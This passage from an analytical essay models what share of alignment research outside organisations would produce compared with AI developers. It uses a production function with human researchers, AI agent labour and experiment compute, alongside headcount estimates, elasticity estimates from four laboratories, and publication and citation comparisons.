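When σ is below 1, human and AI labour are complements, and abundant AI labour raises the outside share towards 50%, the outsiders' share of the researchers. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and abundant AI labour lowers the outside share towards 5%, because agents do so much of the work that the outsiders' researchers hardly affect the total. When σ is exactly 1, the split doesn't depend on the amount of AI labour.

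A σ below 1 isn't enough to make headcount decisive within any realistic range. At σ = 0.8, the outside share would still be only 34% with two million units of AI labour. Someone who thinks agents can make up for most shortages of human time could accept that people are a bottleneck in principle and still expect developers to produce most of the research.

### How many alignment researchers work in each sector?

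McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most detailed public count, lists 67 active organisations working on technical AI safety, with 604 full-time-equivalent staff. Companies that train frontier models employ 90 of them, or 15%, with 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The other 85% includes 50 at the UK AI Security Institute and 31 at METR.

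The count has large gaps. McAleese searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from their websites. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group in the list, objected that much safety work happens in academic groups that don't call it safety. He added that many Chinese groups were missing and that his centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 McAleese had estimated. McAleese agreed that the analysis really estimates how many people work at AI safety organisations. The count may also overstate research staff in places, since it includes programmes such as MATS that mainly train new researchers.

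Other sources give much higher estimates of safety staff at the developers. Olson (2026) made what she called a "rough estimate" for the leading companies in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short digest of the column, gives the total as about 373 full-time staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI, compared with McAleese's 15.

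The gap probably comes from what each source counts as safety work. Mentat points out that the column's counting method isn't public and that alignment research, policy and the handling of abusive users are different jobs. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists seven safety teams at Google DeepMind. Some study how to oversee powerful models or how models work internally. Another handles mitigations, which include banning accounts and training models to refuse requests, so a count that includes it measures more than alignment research.

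Combining Olson's 373 people inside the developers with McAleese's 514 outside gives the developers 42% of the total. This probably overstates the developers' share, because it uses a broader definition of safety work for them than for everyone else. The table shows the example recalculated with both counts, using the same compute split and σ.

| Total AI labour and human weight | Outside share if developers employ 50% of researchers | If they employ 42% | If they employ 15% |
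|---|---|---|---|
| 1, weight 0.1 | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| 20, weight 0.1 | 18% | 21% | 41% |
| 2,000, weight 0.1 | 49% | 57% | 84% |
| 2,000, weight 0.001 | 17% | 20% | 39% |

The choice of headcount barely affects each sector's share when agents are scarce, but it determines which sector does most of the research when agents are abundant and the human weight stays at 0.1. Including the academics and Chinese groups missing from the headcounts would raise the outside share further.

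Counting heads also treats everyone as equally useful. If only a few people are good at choosing problems, as Africa suggests, H should count only those few, and nobody knows how they are split between the sectors.

### Can developers hire their way back to the compute-share result?

Developers can hire to raise the limit that their current staff sets. If they have 95% of the researchers as well as 95% of the compute, the outside share is 5% however much AI labour there is. Both sectors then have the same number of agents per researcher, and in this production function, a sector with 19 times as much of everything produces 19 times as much.

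When agents are abundant, extra staff raise output far more than extra agents do, so a company with plenty of money and compute would pay a great deal for one more good researcher.

To reach 95%, though, developers would need about 9,800 alignment researchers, assuming the 514 people McAleese counts outside the developers all stayed where they are. The four companies in Olson's count employed only slightly more people than that in total.

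Developers could eventually reach a 95% share through growth. McAleese finds that the number of technical safety staff has grown by about 21% a year. If the number of staff outside developers keeps growing at that rate, and developers' safety teams double or triple every year as their total staff have been doing, developers would reach 95% after about four to nine years, depending on the growth rate and on whether they start from 90 people or 373. It would take longer if safety teams grow more slowly than the companies around them, which may well happen.

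If developers hired outside researchers, the split would change faster, because each move adds to one sector and takes from the other. If 17% of the 604 people in McAleese's count moved to developers, the outsiders' share of researchers would fall from 85% to 68%. With 2,000 units of AI labour and a human weight of 0.1, the outsiders' share of output would fall from 84% to 67%. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) note in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that academic experts constantly move to company laboratories and back.

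If output follows headcount, organisations outside the AI developers would keep their share of alignment research only as long as they can retain their staff. If they lost most of their staff to developers, a human bottleneck would split the research between sectors the same way a compute bottleneck would.

### What if outsiders also lack compute for experiments?

The example so far has treated all compute as a way to buy AI labour, but projects also need experiment compute. Call it E, give it a weight of 0.1 and reduce the weight on AI labour to 0.8:

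Y = 1 / (0.1/H + 0.8/A + 0.1/E)

Suppose the two sectors again have equal numbers of researchers, total AI labour is 2,000 and outsiders have 5% of both kinds of compute. If total experiment compute is 1, the outside share is 12%, compared with 49% when experiments need no compute. Outsiders have plenty of agents but spend most of the project waiting for experiments to run. If total experiment compute is 20, the outside share is 40%. As experiment compute becomes scarcer relative to people, the outside share approaches 5%.

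How much this matters depends on the experiments. A university can easily afford half-hour runs on one GPU, like those in Chen and colleagues' study, but probably couldn't afford to retrain a frontier-sized model under several conditions.

#### Estimates from four AI laboratories

The closest empirical estimates come from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Wages at these companies rose relative to the price of compute, and the companies bought more compute per employee. The elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, σ, is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

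Measured this way, σ was 2.58, meaning that compute and researchers substitute for each other easily. For example, a researcher short of compute can design experiments more carefully and run fewer of them.

Whitfill and Wu's second model measures compute by how many near-frontier experiments it could run, because experiments close to the size of the largest models need more compute as those models grow. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies didn't shift towards employing more people and running fewer experiments. This gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that more researchers add nothing without more experiments.

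The data can't show which model is right. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. One of the second model's two inputs is the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is this same ratio, so the assumption holds that input constant. Whitfill and Wu warn that their estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Their headcounts also include staff who don't do research.

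The first estimate isn't very stable either. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when the price of compute was calculated differently. The paper describes the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but 2.58 implies that the inputs are substitutes and 0.89 implies that they are complements, although the data can't distinguish 0.89 from 1, the dividing line.

Neither figure measures how easily agents replace people, which is what σ measured in the two-sector example. Whitfill and Wu compare compute with research labour as a whole, and assume that people did all of that labour before 2025. In their projections, they assume an AI that replaces human researchers perfectly, so there is no human bottleneck. Their σ therefore neither supports nor contradicts the 0.5 in the example.

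The elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute (σ) affects whether a shortage of experiment compute would hold outsiders back. Suppose both sectors have the same amount of effective research labour, outsiders have 5% of the experiment compute, and total experiment compute is a tenth of total labour. With equal weights on the two inputs, outsiders would produce about 40% of the research if σ were 2.58, but 5% if the inputs were perfect complements.

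Much alignment research uses models far smaller than the frontier, which makes the more favourable figure plausible for some of it. The exception is work whose results matter only if they hold for the most capable models. Whitfill and Wu's second model includes a number for how well results from small experiments carry over to large ones. If experiments at a thousandth of the frontier size were just as informative, the same compute would be enough for a thousand times as many.

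#### Inputs that outsiders can't buy

Some research needs information that only developers have. Strauss and colleagues list records of how users interact with a model, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust a model's behaviour, and internal test results. They argue that without these, independent researchers can hardly check developers' safety claims.

When inputs are complements, a missing input reduces output to zero, however many agents or people a group has. Outside researchers could therefore keep a large share of work on open models but lose nearly all the work on how the most widely used systems behave in practice. Strauss and colleagues propose giving accredited researchers and auditors secure access to records of that behavior. In this model, such access could help outsiders more than a large compute grant.

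### The same shares without a human bottleneck

A growing outside share would seem to show that people limit output. But diminishing returns to AI labour could produce exactly the same pattern.

Putting H = 0.5 and h = 0.1 into the first production function and rearranging it gives

Y = 5A / (A + 4.5)

The formula no longer has a term for people, so it could equally describe a sector with no researchers, whose agents search for useful ideas and increasingly repeat one another's work. Then 5 would be the value of everything the agents could find, and 4.5 the amount of AI labour that finds half of it. Developers with 1,900 units of AI labour and outsiders with 100 would both have found nearly everything. The outsiders' share would again be 6%, 18% and 49% when total AI labour was 1, 20 and 2,000.

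Wen and colleagues' agents showed that this kind of repetition is realistic. Even complete data on each sector's compute and output couldn't show whether returns had flattened for lack of people or lack of new ideas.

The two explanations predict different effects from hiring. If developers hired enough people to employ 95% of all researchers, the outside share of alignment research would fall from 49% to 5% under a human bottleneck, but would stay at 49% if agents were repeating one another and people weren't needed.

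A milder form of diminishing returns raises the outside share without making it grow over time. Whitfill and Wu, like Tadepalli, allow for it with a λ that can fall below 1, though they haven't estimated its size. If each sector's output is proportional to A^λ, a λ of 0.5 gives outsiders 19% of the research at every scale, and a λ of 0.25 gives them 32%. An observer who expected 5% and measured 19% might wrongly conclude that human work was holding developers back.

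The number of separate organisations also affects each sector's share. McAleese lists more than 60 outside the developers. Suppose λ is 0.5 within each organisation, 60 equal outside groups share 5% of the compute, four equal developers share the rest, and no organisation repeats another's work. Outsiders would then produce about 47% of the research, again assuming the research needs no people. In practice, groups that rent the same model and read the same papers would often have the same ideas, so their share would be lower.

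### Share of papers and share of influence

The production function treats research output as a single quantity, but people disagree about how to measure it. Papers are the easiest measure to count, and Strauss and colleagues found 9,439 on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities, and split the credit for joint papers according to the number of authors from each institution.

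| | Companies | Universities | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 | 30% |
| Citations of those papers | 119,845 | 78,858 | 60% |
| Papers on safety and reliability | 255 | 438 | 37% |

The universities wrote more than twice as many papers, but the companies' papers received more citations in total. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. After adjusting for topic, Strauss and colleagues estimate that a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the 1% most cited.

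These shares are a poor guide to each sector's share of alignment research. Strauss and colleagues' safety category also includes privacy, bias and policy. Companies concentrated on alignment and testing, while universities did much of the work on bias. The sample covers only some universities, leaves out non-profits and government institutes, and ends before agents were doing much research.

Citations also reflect more than quality. A paper about a widely used product attracts attention partly because of the product. Strauss and colleagues note that universities often establish the basic ideas that companies later refine, and citation counts don't reflect that. But the dataset also undercounts company citations, because it lacks the figure for one OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations.

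Even so, the gap shows how sectors could produce equal shares of output but have unequal influence. Company papers in the sample averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers. If outsiders produced 49% of all research results, as in the example's last row, and this gap persisted, they would receive about 21% of the citations.

Published work also misses much of what developers do. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found only 80 papers on safe AI development at three leading companies, and its method excluded research that the companies never published or released in another form. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used titles to classify publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that safety's share had fallen steadily at Anthropic. A reader pointed out that the count left out a separate alignment blog, the only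 place where many of Anthropic's safety posts appear. Another said that developers rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, so nobody can work out safety's true share from public documents.

A developer's research can have an effect without being published. If its agents find a way to make a model more honest, its staff can use the method in the next training run. An outside group with an equally good method has to persuade a developer to use it. The group may also do a different kind of work, such as showing in one paper, with very little compute, that a developer's honesty test doesn't measure honesty.
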